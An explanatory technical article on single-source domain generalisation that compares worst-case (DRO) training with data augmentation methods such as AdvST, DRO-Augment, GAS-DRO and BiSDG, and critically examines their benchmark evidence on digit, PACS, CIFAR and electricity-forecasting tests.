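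## Searching for the worst case among plausible transformations

A combined approach searches for the worst case only among changes that a person has approved or that a generative model can produce.

For example, a search over standard transformations can make a digit's background greyer by reducing the contrast. Unlike a pixel search, it can't erase the top stroke of a seven unless cutout, which blanks out part of the image, covers that stroke. The developer can therefore allow larger changes with less risk of wrong labels.

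Some risk remains, because the search favours any mistakes in the list, such as a rotation that turns a six into a nine.

### How AdvST works

Zheng and colleagues call their method AdvST, for adversarial learning with semantics transformations. A semantics transformation is a chain of up to three different standard augmentations with adjustable strengths. For example,

$$\tau(x;\omega) = o_h\big(o_b(x;\omega_b);\omega_h\big)$$

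changes the brightness of image $x$ by $\omega_b$ and then its hue by $\omega_h$. The chains draw on 12 augmentations:

| Type of change | Augmentations (number of adjustable strengths) |
|---|---|
| Colour and tone | Hue, saturation and brightness (3), contrast (1), inversion (1), solarising (1), sharpness (1) |
| Geometry | Shearing (2), shifting (2), rotation (1), scaling (1) |
| No adjustable strength | Equalising, posterising, cutout |

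For each training image, the program takes four steps:

1. Draw a length of one, two or three with equal probability, then draw a chain of that length.
2. Choose starting strengths and apply the chain to the image.
3. Calculate how each strength affects the loss, and change the strengths in the direction that raises it.
4. Repeat the third step, up to 20 times for digits, then store the final image with its original label.

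The update in the third step is

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + \eta\,\nabla_\omega\Big\{\ell\big(\theta;(\tau(x;\omega),y)\big) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\big\|z(\tau(x;\omega)) - z(x)\big\|_2^2\Big\},$$

where $z$ is the list of features in the network, as in ADA. The penalty is there to stop the search from destroying the content of the image. It also works against turning a six into a nine, as long as the network gives the two digits different features.

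The gradient with respect to the strengths comes from the gradient with respect to the pixels:

$$\nabla_\omega \ell = \Big(\frac{\partial \tau(x;\omega)}{\partial \omega}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_x \ell.$$

For a rotation, this formula combines 3,072 pixel gradients into one number, which shows whether a slightly larger angle would raise or lower the loss. A chain has at most seven adjustable strengths, and each changes many pixels together, whereas ADA's search moves every pixel separately.

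The search adjusts the transformations in a randomly drawn chain, but it cannot adjust equalising, posterising or cutout. If every possible chain is available, one draw in ten contains no other transformations, so the search has nothing to adjust.

In the digit experiment, the program alternates 50 times between a training pass and a search over all 10,000 images. Every search starts from the original images, whereas ADA can start from images it has already altered. To save memory, the program keeps altered images only from the latest two to five searches.

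Zheng and colleagues also add two terms to the training loss. A contrastive term pulls together the features of images with the same label and pushes apart those of images with different labels. An entropy term discourages overconfident predictions. A variant, AdvST-ME, also uses ME-ADA's entropy term in the search.

### A smaller ambiguity set

AdvST solves a DRO problem whose ambiguity set is part of a Wasserstein ball. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the distributions that the chains can produce from the training data, the set is

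$$\mathcal{U} = \{Q \in \mathcal{Q} : D(Q,P_0) \le \rho\}.$$

Every distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ also lies in the full ball of radius $\rho$, so

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \sup_{Q:\,D(Q,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell].$$

The model no longer has to withstand scattered speckles or missing strokes, so the developer can use a larger radius. But the model gets no protection against changes the chains cannot produce, such as a photograph behind the digit.

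With a penalty in place of the radius, the problem again splits into separate searches:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim G}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_{\omega}\Big\{\ell\big(\theta;(\tau(x_i;\omega),y_i)\big) - \gamma\, c\big(\tau(x_i;\omega),x_i\big)\Big\}\right],$$

where $G$ is the distribution from which the program draws chains and $c$ is half the squared feature distance. The objective takes an average over kinds of change, as standard augmentation does, and a maximum over their strengths, as DRO does.

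Zheng and colleagues' proof of this formula has two gaps. Their definition of $\mathcal{Q}$ gives each chain one set of strengths for all images, while the formula and the program choose strengths separately for each image. If one digit has a higher loss when brighter and another when darker, a shared strength cannot produce both worst cases. The proof also assumes that the Wasserstein distance of a mixture equals the average distance of its parts, but the mixture's distance can be smaller. Both gaps close if the strengths may differ between images and the penalty measures how far each image moves. AdvST then remains a form of DRO, though its set of distributions and its penalty differ slightly from the paper's.

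### The three points with a restricted search

The points at 0, 1 and 2, with a loss of $x^2/2$, show what the restriction can achieve. The unrestricted search moved points to the right and never reached a domain near −5. Now suppose a person knows that moving a point left by any distance $s$ up to 6 leaves its label correct. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the search maximises

$$\tfrac12(x-s)^2 - 0.05\,s^2 \quad\text{for } 0\le s\le 6.$$

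Without the limit on $s$, the supremum would be infinite, because the penalty is below the curvature of the loss. With the limit, the maximum is at $s = 6$ for all three points, which move to −6, −5 and −4. Random shifts, with $s$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 6, put only one copy in six between −6 and −4.

The search therefore prepares the model better for a domain near −5. But if the next domain is near −2, random shifts put a third of the copies between −3 and −1, while the search puts none there. Searching for the strongest permitted change helps when the new domain lies near the edge of the range the list allows, and can waste effort when it lies in the middle. In real training, the loss changes as the model learns, so later searches may stop elsewhere.

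Gradient ascent may also fail to find the maximum. Starting from $s = 0$, a small step left lowers the loss for the points at 1 and 2, and the slope is zero for the point at 0, so all three points stay where they are. The point at 2 reaches −4 only if the search starts with a shift of more than about 2.2. The result can therefore depend as much on the choice of starting strengths as on the search.

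### Where AdvST's gain comes from

Zheng and colleagues tested the parts of AdvST-ME on the four unseen digit collections:

| Search over transformations | Contrastive term | Entropy term | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 59.3 |
| Yes | No | No | 77.0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 77.8 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 78.8 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80.0 |

The first row has the same average as ME-ADA elsewhere in the paper, so it probably shows the results of a search over pixels. If so, the 17.7-point gain is strong evidence that searching over transformations works better than searching over pixels on this benchmark.

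It does not show that the search works better than random draws, because neither the main text nor the appendix includes a control that applies the same transformations at random strengths. Such a control would have been easy to run by setting the number of uphill steps to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. In Cho and Chunara's experiments, which used a different set-up, random augmentation averaged 71.8% on Digits, so the transformations alone may well account for most of the gain.

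Two further results suggest that the details of the search matter little. Changing the penalty altered average accuracy by less than 2 points on both Digits and PACS. Adding the entropy term to the search changed accuracy on Digits from 80.1% to 80.0%. These results could also be explained by every version of the search finding similarly useful strengths, so they don't replace the missing control.

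The choice of transformations matters. When Zheng and colleagues removed one of the 12 at a time, average accuracy on Digits fell in every case. Contrast was the most important transformation for SVHN, colour for MNIST-M, shifting for SYN and scaling for USPS, whose digits are larger than MNIST's. But removing shifting raised accuracy on MNIST-M. A developer who does not know the next domain can't tell which transformations will help or hurt.

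To examine coverage directly, Zheng and colleagues also passed 1,000 images from each source through a network trained with ERM and plotted the features in two dimensions. Most images from ADA and ME-ADA lay close to the MNIST digits, while AdvST's images spread across the area occupied by the unseen collections. This supports their claim that pixel searches stay too close to the source. However, two-dimensional plots of this kind distort distances, and the comparison did not include randomly transformed images.

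### Augmenting first and penalising steepness afterwards

A developer can also use random augmentation for the large changes and DRO for the small ones. Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis (2025), in *DRO-Augment Framework*, first augment each batch of images and then minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i + r\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x \ell_i\|^q\right)^{1/q},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on augmented image $i$. With $q = 2$, this is the approximation for a small Wasserstein radius $r$ that also arises in ordinary DRO. The difference is that the ball surrounds the augmented data instead of the original data. The program doesn't search for worst-case images, because the gradient term stands in for their effect.

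The experiments used AugMix and two other kinds of augmentation. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and NoisyMix combines mixing with added noise and a term that keeps predictions stable. CIFAR-100-C is a version of CIFAR-100 with the same kinds of corruption as CIFAR-10-C. The average accuracies in per cent were:

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10-C, no penalty | CIFAR-10-C, with penalty | CIFAR-100-C, no penalty | CIFAR-100-C, with penalty |
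|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 79.69 | 81.19 | 52.62 | 54.08 |
| AugMix | 87.09 | 88.22 | 61.28 | 62.82 |
| NoisyMix | 91.15 | 91.69 | 71.01 | 71.56 |

Each pair in this comparison uses the same augmentation with and without the DRO term, a control that AdvST lacks. The DRO term added about 1.1 points on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the three augmentations. Augmentation alone added between 5 and 17 points to the 74.39% scored by ordinary training. The gain from DRO was smallest for NoisyMix, the strongest augmentation, which suggests that the benefits of the two methods partly overlap.

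The largest improvements were on noise and blur. At the highest severity, the penalty raised AugMix's accuracy on impulse noise from 59.0% to 66.6%. But it lowered Mixup's accuracy under changed contrast from 65.1% to 61.2%. One might expect a penalty on small pixel movements to help most with fine detail. ME-ADA's results on the same benchmark had a similar pattern.

Hu and colleagues also attacked the networks with gradient searches that changed each pixel by a small amount. On MNIST, with changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range, the penalty raised accuracy from 30.5% to 37.5% for Mixup, from 52.6% to 58.9% for AugMix and from 72.8% to 80.9% for NoisyMix. Across three attack strengths, accuracy rose by an average of about 7 percentage points on MNIST and 5 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

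The MNIST baseline looks suspicious, though. Without augmentation, the network scored exactly 9.74% at all three attack strengths. MNIST has 974 eights among its 10,000 test digits, so a network that classified every test digit as an eight would get the same score. The baseline may have a fault unrelated to the attack, so the absolute figures deserve less weight than the differences within each pair.

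The corruptions and the attacks both alter test images from the source collection by a fixed procedure, so neither test involves a new natural domain. The results show that a gradient penalty can add to the benefit of augmentation when the changes are small or noisy, but they are not evidence that it helps with sketches or house numbers.

### Letting a generative model define the set

Where nobody can write a list of transformations, as with most numerical records, a generative model might supply the plausible changes. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data step by step. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, extend the method to other generators, including variational autoencoders, which compress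 data into a few random numbers and reconstruct it. They call the extended method GAS-DRO. It solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\psi:\, J(\psi)\le\epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{P_\psi}\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\big],$$

where $\psi$ are the generator's parameters, $P_\psi$ is the distribution of the data it produces, and $J(\psi)$ is its reconstruction loss on the training data. For a diffusion model, $J$ measures how well the generator predicts the noise that the program has added to real examples. The cap $\epsilon$ plays the part of the radius. A generator can change its output to raise the predictor's loss, as long as it still reconstructs the training data well enough.

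Training starts with a generator fitted to the source data. The generator samples randomly, so the program cannot follow the gradient through the generated data in the usual way. Instead, it uses a reinforcement learning technique that measures the predictor's loss on each generated example and makes high-loss examples more likely. A penalty on $J$ rises when the generator exceeds the cap and falls when it is below. The program then generates a new dataset, trains the predictor on it and repeats.

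The cap on $J$ also bounds the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0\|P_\psi)$, apart from terms that do not depend on $\psi$. This order of arguments allows new examples, whereas an ordinary KL ball bounds $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|P_0)$, which rules them out.

But the reversed divergence hardly restricts what those examples look like. Suppose a generator draws 90% of its output from the training distribution and 10% from pure noise. Its density is at least 0.9 times the training density everywhere, so

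$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0\|P_\psi) \le \log\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.105.$$

The bound is the same whatever the 10% contains, so plausibility must come mainly from the generator's design and earlier training, which make some outputs much easier to reach than others.

### What the generative tests covered

Both papers by Wen and Yang test forecasting on hourly electricity records. The predictor trained on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024. The 14 test sets came from earlier years in California and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom, so these were real changes of time and place. The average squared errors were:

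| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 |
| KL-based DRO | 0.0288 |
| Training with ordinary samples from the diffusion model | 0.0271 |
| GAS-DRO with the diffusion model | 0.0163 |

The fourth row is a useful control because it uses the same kind of generator without the worst-case search. Generated data reduced the error by about 40%, and the search reduced it by another 40%. This is better evidence for searching among plausible changes than AdvST's ablation, although it concerns forecasting instead of images.

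The size of the set mattered more than it did for AdvST. The best cap was $\epsilon = 0.015$. A smaller cap kept the generated data too close to the training data, and a larger one trained the predictor to handle irrelevant cases. Wen and Yang chose the cap by average performance on validation datasets. If those datasets included the new regions, Wen and Yang used information that a developer facing an unseen domain would not have.

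The 2026 paper also includes a small image test, in which a classifier with only eight hidden neurons was trained on 4,096 MNIST digits at 14 by 14 pixels. Its accuracy on USPS was 60.2% with ordinary training, 65.5% with Wasserstein DRO and 71.8% with GAS-DRO. USPS is a natural new domain, but it is the one most like MNIST. The classifier was so small that it reached only 85.6% on MNIST with ordinary training, and LeNet trained with ERM does better on USPS than any of these versions. The augmentation baseline added only faint random noise, so the test does not compare GAS-DRO with rotation, scaling or recolouring.

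The generator is fitted to source data, so it needs enough of that data to learn a realistic distribution, but no data from the new domain. This keeps the method within single-source domain generalisation and limits what the generator can produce. A generator trained only on white digits on black backgrounds has little basis for producing digits on photographic backgrounds.

A general-purpose image generator could produce such backgrounds because it was trained on millions of other pictures. The developer would then be relying on those pictures as well as the source domain, and some of them may come from the domain that is supposed to be unseen. A fair comparison would have to give the competing methods the same outside knowledge, for example through pretraining.

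Wen and Yang express part of this limitation mathematically. They call a generator $\Gamma$-expressive if, for every possible test distribution, some setting of its parameters produces a distribution within Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of it. A larger $\Gamma$ adds to the error in finding the true worst case. The definition does not require that setting to satisfy the cap on reconstruction loss, so a flexible generator could have a small $\Gamma$ even if all the permitted settings produce only data close to the training data.

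In *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026) give the generator a smaller role. It learns the ordinary distribution and supplies starting points, which a Wasserstein search then moves to raise the loss. The search can reach points the generator would not produce, so plausibility again depends on the distance penalty.

Cheng and colleagues' worst-case example is a portfolio of six investment funds. They trained the generator on daily returns from 2023 and 2024 and tested on returns from 2025. They tried penalties of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 on half the squared distance, and 10 gave the best result. Moderate shifts thus did better than very small or very large ones, but they compared the penalties on the test period, so the example does not show how to choose one beforehand.

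### Choosing a combination without target data

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) treats augmentation and DRO as separate choices. Augmentation changes the reference distribution at the centre of the ambiguity set, while DRO determines how far the set extends around it. A third choice is whether to train against the worst or the best distribution in the set. In these terms, DRO-Augment uses a small Wasserstein ball centred on an augmented distribution.

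Combining methods does not always add anything. For linear regression with squared error, Hanselle and colleagues prove that applying Mixup before adding random noise gives the same solutions as adding noise alone at a different strength. This result does not hold for every loss and model, so developers usually have to test whether two methods complement each other.

They ran such an experiment on CIFAR-10-C with a network called ResNet-18. Their Wasserstein DRO takes gradient steps on the pixels within a fixed radius. The augmentations were random noise and Mixup, so the experiment does not test rotations, colour changes or AdvST's search over strengths. It does compare the basic objectives with equal tuning budgets. Hanselle and colleagues selected the settings for each method either on clean images or on corruptions from groups other than the one in the test:

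| Method | Error, settings chosen on clean images (%) | Error, settings chosen on other corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| Random noise | 25.0 | 22.4 |
| Mixup | 23.0 | 22.1 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 19.5 | 16.7 |
| KL-based reweighting | 26.0 | 25.3 |

Wasserstein DRO did best here, and reweighting did no better than ERM. The ranking changed on a different task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The model was trained on preferences about helpfulness and tested on preferences about harmlessness. With settings chosen on the source data, the error was 49.0% for ERM, 40.1% for Wasserstein DRO and 38.8% for random noise.

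The benefit of combining methods depended heavily on the data used to choose among them. When Hanselle and colleagues chose methods using other corruptions, the best single method had an error of 16.7% on CIFAR-10-C and the best combination 14.8%. When they chose using only clean images, the errors were 24.4% and 24.0%. Wasserstein DRO on its own would have reached 19.5%, but accuracy on clean images did not identify it as the best choice. A developer with a single training domain has the same problem, and adding more candidate methods does not show which will work best on unseen domains.

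## Which approach performs better on unseen domains

On the usual image benchmarks, random standard augmentation mostly does better than a worst-case search over pixels, and a worst-case search over standard transformations does better still. Heidari and colleagues published a broad comparison in April 2026, in which their own method, BiSDG, came first. They give no ERM scores for PACS or DomainNet. Cugu, Mancini and colleagues (2022) report both in *Attention Consistency on Visual Corruptions for Single-Source Domain Generalization*, and the table uses their figures. Each number is the average accuracy on the unseen domains, in per cent, after training on MNIST or on photographs:

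| Method | What it adds to the training data | Digits | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 49.3 | 33.3 | 23.8 |
| ADA | Worst case over pixels | 54.6 | 37.8 | 24.3 |
| ME-ADA | Worst case over pixels, with an entropy term | 59.3 | 39.6 | 24.7 |
| RandAugment | Random standard transformations | 66.4 | 44.6 | 26.3 |
| AdvST | Worst case over standard transformations | 80.1 | 64.1 | 27.1 |
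| BiSDG | Fixed groups of standard transformations, plus a small worst-case penalty | 82.7 | 65.3 | 28.3 |

ADA beats ERM by 5.3 points on Digits, 4.5 on PACS and 0.5 on DomainNet, while RandAugment beats ERM by 17.1, 11.3 and 2.5 points. All the methods do badly on DomainNet, where even BiSDG misclassifies more than 70% of the images and recognises only 7.1% of the quick drawings.

### Scores from different training recipes

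The table combines several experiments. Its scores for ADA, ME-ADA, RandAugment and AdvST are the same as those Zheng and colleagues had published in 2023. Their RandAugment scores on PACS and DomainNet match those of Cugu and colleagues in every domain, so it seems nobody reran RandAugment under AdvST's conditions.

Those conditions were quite different. Cugu and colleagues trained for 30 epochs in batches of 128, or about 360 updates on their 1,499 PACS photographs. Zheng and colleagues trained AdvST for 50 epochs in batches of 32, or about 2,350 updates if each epoch covers the photographs once. On DomainNet, AdvST was trained for 200 epochs and RandAugment for 30. AdvST's lead of 19.5 points on PACS may therefore be partly due to longer training. The lead also varies by domain, from 1.4 points on art paintings to 26.4 on cartoons and 30.7 on sketches.

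Cugu and colleagues' own experiments compare random changes with pixel searches more cleanly, because every method used the same network (ResNet-18) and training recipe. The experiments also include a third benchmark, in which models train on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The models are then tested on images from DomainNet's six domains, using the ten categories that the two datasets share.

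| Method | PACS | COCO | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 33.3 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| MixUp | 31.0 | 46.5 | 24.1 |
| CutOut | 36.7 | 51.3 | 24.1 |
| ME-ADA | 36.4 | 51.7 | 24.5 |
| RandAugment | 44.6 | 56.0 | 26.3 |
| AugMix | 40.8 | 56.8 | 26.5 |
| Random corruptions | 47.1 | 58.6 | 26.7 |

The last row is Cugu and colleagues' own augmentation, which involves no search and randomly applies one of 22 corruptions, such as fog, blur or the removal of low frequencies. RandAugment, AugMix and the random corruptions each beat ME-ADA on all three benchmarks, and ME-ADA was slightly worse than ERM on COCO.

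However, MixUp and CutOut, which each apply a single kind of change, did little better than ERM or did worse. Variety seems to matter a great deal. The random corruptions scored 47.1% on PACS with the full set, but 35.5% with only noise, 36.8% with only blur and 40.4% with only weather effects. Cugu and colleagues also trained the network to focus on the same part of an image before and after corruption, which raised accuracy by another 1.1 points on PACS and 1.4 on COCO.

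### How BiSDG uses both approaches

BiSDG starts with five groups of three standard transformations. One group changes hue, contrast and tone, and another rotates, shifts and shears. The program applies each group to the whole training set, which gives five surrogate domains that stand in for unseen ones.

A small extra network, the prompt encoder, learns to adjust the classifier to each domain. It takes a batch of images and outputs two lists of numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which rescale the classifier's features $z$:

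$$\tilde z = \gamma \odot \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the features in the batch. Training alternates between two steps. The program updates the classifier on the original images, and then updates the encoder so that the adjusted classifier has a lower loss on the surrogate domains.

The worst-case part is a penalty in the classifier's update:

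$$\lambda \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\epsilon)\big),$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of predicted probabilities for image $x$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1$. It asks for nearly the same prediction when the pixels move slightly. If a movement of length 1 is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a digit image, each value changes by only 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty therefore makes the classifier smoother around the training images and does not imitate a new domain.

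Without this penalty, average accuracy on Digits fell from 82.7% to 79.2%. The loss was largest on MNIST-M (5.1 points) and smallest on SVHN (2.0 points). So a small worst-case term helps, but most of BiSDG's 33-point lead over ERM comes from something else, probably the surrogate domains. The ablation can't confirm this because it didn't include a version without surrogate domains.

BiSDG's lead over AdvST is less certain than it looks in the table. Its settings are the ones that scored best on SYN, one of the test collections. On PACS it leads by 1.2 points, but the standard deviations between runs in single domains are 1.4 to 2.0 points. BiSDG's encoder also works on batches, and if it processes a batch from the new domain at test time, as the formulas imply, BiSDG uses unlabelled information that ADA and RandAugment do not use.

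Heidari and colleagues describe BiSDG as the best method on all four digit datasets, but their Digits table omits L2D, a 2021 method that scored 87.3% on MNIST-M against BiSDG's 85.2%.

### A comparison in which ADA comes out ahead

In Cho and Chunara's comparison, RandAugment beats ADA on Digits by 71.8% to 54.6%, but ADA narrowly beats RandAugment on PACS by 50.9% to 49.5%.

They apparently did not train ADA themselves. Their PACS scores for ERM and ADA match, to the second decimal, those in *Learning to Diversify for Single Domain Generalization* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2021), which introduced L2D. The comparison is thus between a new RandAugment run and older ADA runs, and the difference of 1.4 points could be chance. In Cugu and colleagues' experiments, RandAugment's average PACS score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs.

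The network is another difference. Cho and Chunara used AlexNet, a design from 2012, on PACS, while the scores in Heidari and colleagues' table come from ResNet-18:

| Network | ERM | ADA | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 33.3 | 37.8 | 44.6 |
| AlexNet | 46.4 | 50.9 | 49.5 |

ADA gains 4.5 points over ERM in both rows, but RandAugment's gain falls from 11.3 points to 3.1, so RandAugment's weak result with AlexNet needs explaining. ERM's low score with ResNet-18 may have left more room for improvement. That score depends on the training recipe as well as the network, since Fan and colleagues obtained 42.2% for ERM with ResNet-18. The number and strength of the random transformations could also matter. In the PEER experiments, Cho and colleagues reached 55.6% on PACS with plain random augmentation and the same network design as Cho and Chunara. That score would put RandAugment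 well ahead of ADA again.

The ranking of methods also depends on the test domain. In Cho and Chunara's results, RandAugment classifies 57.5% of sketches correctly, compared with 48.3% for ADA and 42.0% for ERM. On art paintings it scores 49.1%, below both ADA (58.7%) and ERM (54.4%). Random augmentation would appear to hurt accuracy on a benchmark with more paintings and fewer sketches.

Something similar happened on two other benchmarks. On Office-Home, which contains everyday objects in four styles, RandAugment averaged 50.0%, against 53.9% for ERM. It improved accuracy on clipart but reduced it on art and on product photographs. On VLCS, which combines four collections of ordinary photographs, RandAugment was worse than ERM in every unseen collection and averaged 72.4% against 76.9%. Strong recolouring and distortion may prepare a model for drawings but not for photographs from another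 collection. On Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife pictures from cameras in different places, RandAugment improved accuracy from 20.6% to 23.2%. ADA was not included in these three tests, so they do not show whether it would have been safer.

### How much the search adds

AdvST's high scores could come from its search, its transformations or its additional loss terms. A few results from other methods help separate their effects.

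RSDA, an earlier method by Volpi and Murino, also looks for the worst case among standard transformations, but by trial and error. In Fan and colleagues' set-up, it tests random combinations of three transformations on 1,000 training images, selects the one on which the model does worst, and repeats this every 1,000 training steps. RSDA averages 68.5% on Digits, only 2.1 points more than RandAugment, and scores about 7 points less on SVHN. Picking the hardest of several random combinations therefore seems to add little, although a gradient search over strengths may find harder ones.

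Wang and colleagues' L2D offers a similar test with generated styles. It passes each image through convolutions with newly drawn random weights, then shifts the result by learned amounts. One term in its objective minimises the information that the generated images share with the originals. On PACS with AlexNet, L2D scored 55.2%, compared with 53.6% without that term and 45.4% without any generated images. Most of the gain came from adding varied images, and optimising them to differ from the originals added 1.6 points.

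Random augmentation also improves considerably when the model's weights are averaged over training. On Digits, the two averaging methods described earlier reached 78.9% and 81.1%, close to AdvST's 80.1%, although the better one was tuned on target data. On PACS, they reached 58.4% and 59.4%, compared with 64.1% for AdvST, but with a different network. For images, there is good evidence that standard transformations help and much weaker evidence that searching among them helps further. Wen and Yang's electricity forecasts are still the clearest case where a search over plausible changes reduced the error.

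### Why pixel searches lag behind

Wang and colleagues observe that the images from M-ADA and ME-ADA are indistinguishable from the originals. One reason is that a pixel search changes each image differently, whereas a new domain usually changes all images in a similar way, for instance by making them darker.

Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compare the two cases mathematically. Suppose that a change $\delta$ may have a length of at most $\varepsilon$, and that $\varepsilon$ is small. The worst average loss is then approximately

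$$\text{separate changes: } \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x \ell\|\big] \qquad \text{one shared change: } \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[\nabla_x \ell]\big\|.$$

In a simple example, two one-pixel images have loss gradients of 1 and −1, so brightening raises the loss on the first and lowers it equally on the second. Separate changes of size $\varepsilon$ can brighten the first image and darken the second, which raises the average loss by $\varepsilon$. A shared change adds nothing to the average loss because the gradients cancel. A model trained with separate changes therefore has to resist many combinations that no real domain is likely to contain.

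Xin and colleagues therefore train with one shared change per domain, and they report better results than ERM on several kinds of shift. With a single training domain, the method applies the same small change to every image, which is not enough to turn a photograph into a sketch.

The size of the perturbations also matters. In Fan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, standard adversarial training, which uses very small perturbations, averaged 61.6%, against 73.8% for ERM and 75.7% for ADA. Even under the mildest corruptions it trailed ERM by almost 15 points. ADA's larger perturbations avoid this loss, but ADA beat ERM by only 1.9 points on average. Changing only the network's normalisation layers, with no altered images, raised ERM's score to 82.0%.

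These results are evidence against using pixel searches to create new domains. The searches could still play a smaller role, since BiSDG's penalty and DRO-Augment's gradient term both improved accuracy when standard augmentation supplied the large changes.

### How far to trust plots of coverage

Coverage may explain much of this pattern, but it is hard to measure well. The most direct evidence is the feature plots described earlier, in which AdvST's images overlap with the unseen collections far more than ADA's do.

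Zheng and colleagues drew the plots with UMAP, which keeps near neighbours together better than it preserves distances. They set the minimum distance between points to 0.9, a high value that spreads the points out and can make a cloud look broader.

The features are also a problem, because the ERM network that produced them was trained only on white digits on black. It may give similar features to a digit on a photographic background and to an inverted digit because it has not learned to distinguish such images. Their points would then overlap even though the images have little in common.

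The plots also show all target images in grey, without distinguishing their labels. If altered sevens landed among real threes, the plot would show good coverage, but training on those sevens would not help the model recognise threes and might even make it worse at doing so.

For these reasons, the plots are better evidence that ADA stays near the source than that AdvST covers the targets. A more informative measure would be the distance from each target image to the nearest training image with the same label, measured in the features of a network trained on many kinds of images. Researchers could use this distance to compare ADA, AdvST and random augmentation.

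Accuracy is a more practical indicator of coverage. Zheng and colleagues trained an ERM model on each of the five digit collections and tested it on the other four. Models trained on MNIST-M transferred poorly to SYN, and vice versa. Even real data from one unseen domain may therefore prepare a model poorly for another, which helps explain why no method in their comparison is best everywhere.

### Training on several domains

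A developer with several training domains can use group DRO, treating each domain as a group. The best-known test of this is DomainBed, a standardised comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) that included group DRO. According to *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022), no method in DomainBed reliably outperformed well-tuned ERM. This is unsurprising for group DRO, because reweighting photographs, paintings and cartoons does not add sketches to the training data.

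Li and colleagues attribute the erratic ranking of methods in DomainBed to the complexity of the trained models. A complex model can fit the peculiarities of the training domains, while a very simple one fits nothing well. In their view, the methods differ mostly in how much they happen to limit complexity. They recommend ERM with ordinary regularisation. The developer chooses its strength by holding out one training domain at a time, which requires at least two training domains.

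Additional domains can matter more than the choice of method. In Fan and colleagues' experiments on PACS, ERM averaged 60.7% when trained on one domain and 79.9% when trained on three. Part of this gain comes from having more images, but it is far larger than ADA's gains on the same benchmark. Worst-case augmentation also helps less with three training domains. Using ResNet-18 in that setting, Wang and colleagues report 81.4% for ADA and 82.1% for ME-ADA, only 1.5 and 2.2 points above Fan and colleagues' ERM score.

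The networks in these comparisons are old, and even ResNet-18 dates from 2015. Much larger models pretrained on sketches, paintings and house numbers would start from a higher baseline, and the methods could rank differently.

### What a general-purpose method cannot know

Some of the difficulty would remain with any network or training method. Suppose that in the training domain all hearts are red and all squares are blue. In one new domain, people label objects by shape, so a blue heart is labelled a heart. In another, they label by colour, so the same blue heart is labelled a square. The training data fit both rules equally well, and a model that labels blue hearts correctly in one domain must get them wrong in the other. Randomly recolouring the training images assumes that the new domain labels objects by shape.

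Li and colleagues make a related point with a bound on how much worse ERM can be than the best model of the same kind. They assume that the training domains and the new domain are random draws from one population of domains. With $n$ training domains of $m$ examples each, and losses between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$:

$$\text{excess loss} \le 2\big(\mathcal{R}_n + \mathcal{R}_{mn}\big) + \Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\Big)\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}.$$

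The $\mathcal{R}$ terms measure how easily the model can fit random patterns in $mn$ examples or $n$ domains. The large square root at the end depends on the number of domains but not the number of examples, so adding more MNIST digits would not lower it. For $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 1$ it equals 2.7, which is more than the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative. The square root falls below 1 only with eight or more domains.

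With an empty bound, this theory gives a developer with one domain no assurance, but that does not prove ERM will fail. According to Li and colleagues, proving that a method beats ERM requires showing either that it needs less data to approach the best model or that its models can extrapolate to new domains. Extrapolation probably requires an assumption about how domains differ. Standard augmentation makes one through its list of changes, and DRO through its ambiguity set. Both can fail if the next domain differs in some other way.

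How well a method performs also depends on the type of shift. Xin and colleagues distinguish diversity shift, in which an irrelevant feature such as drawing style takes new values, from correlation shift, in which a feature such as colour keeps its values but becomes linked to different labels. They cite earlier work in which algorithms that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. PACS and DomainNet mainly test diversity shift, so the scores at the start of this section provide little evidence about performance under correlation shift.

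### Changes aimed at a known shift

A developer who knows something about the unseen domain can choose augmentations to match it. For example, if they know that USPS digits are larger than MNIST's, they can include enlargement, which mattered most for USPS in Zheng and colleagues' tests. This differs from what Cho and Chunara call "targeted augmentation", in which the program selects changes based on the model's loss.

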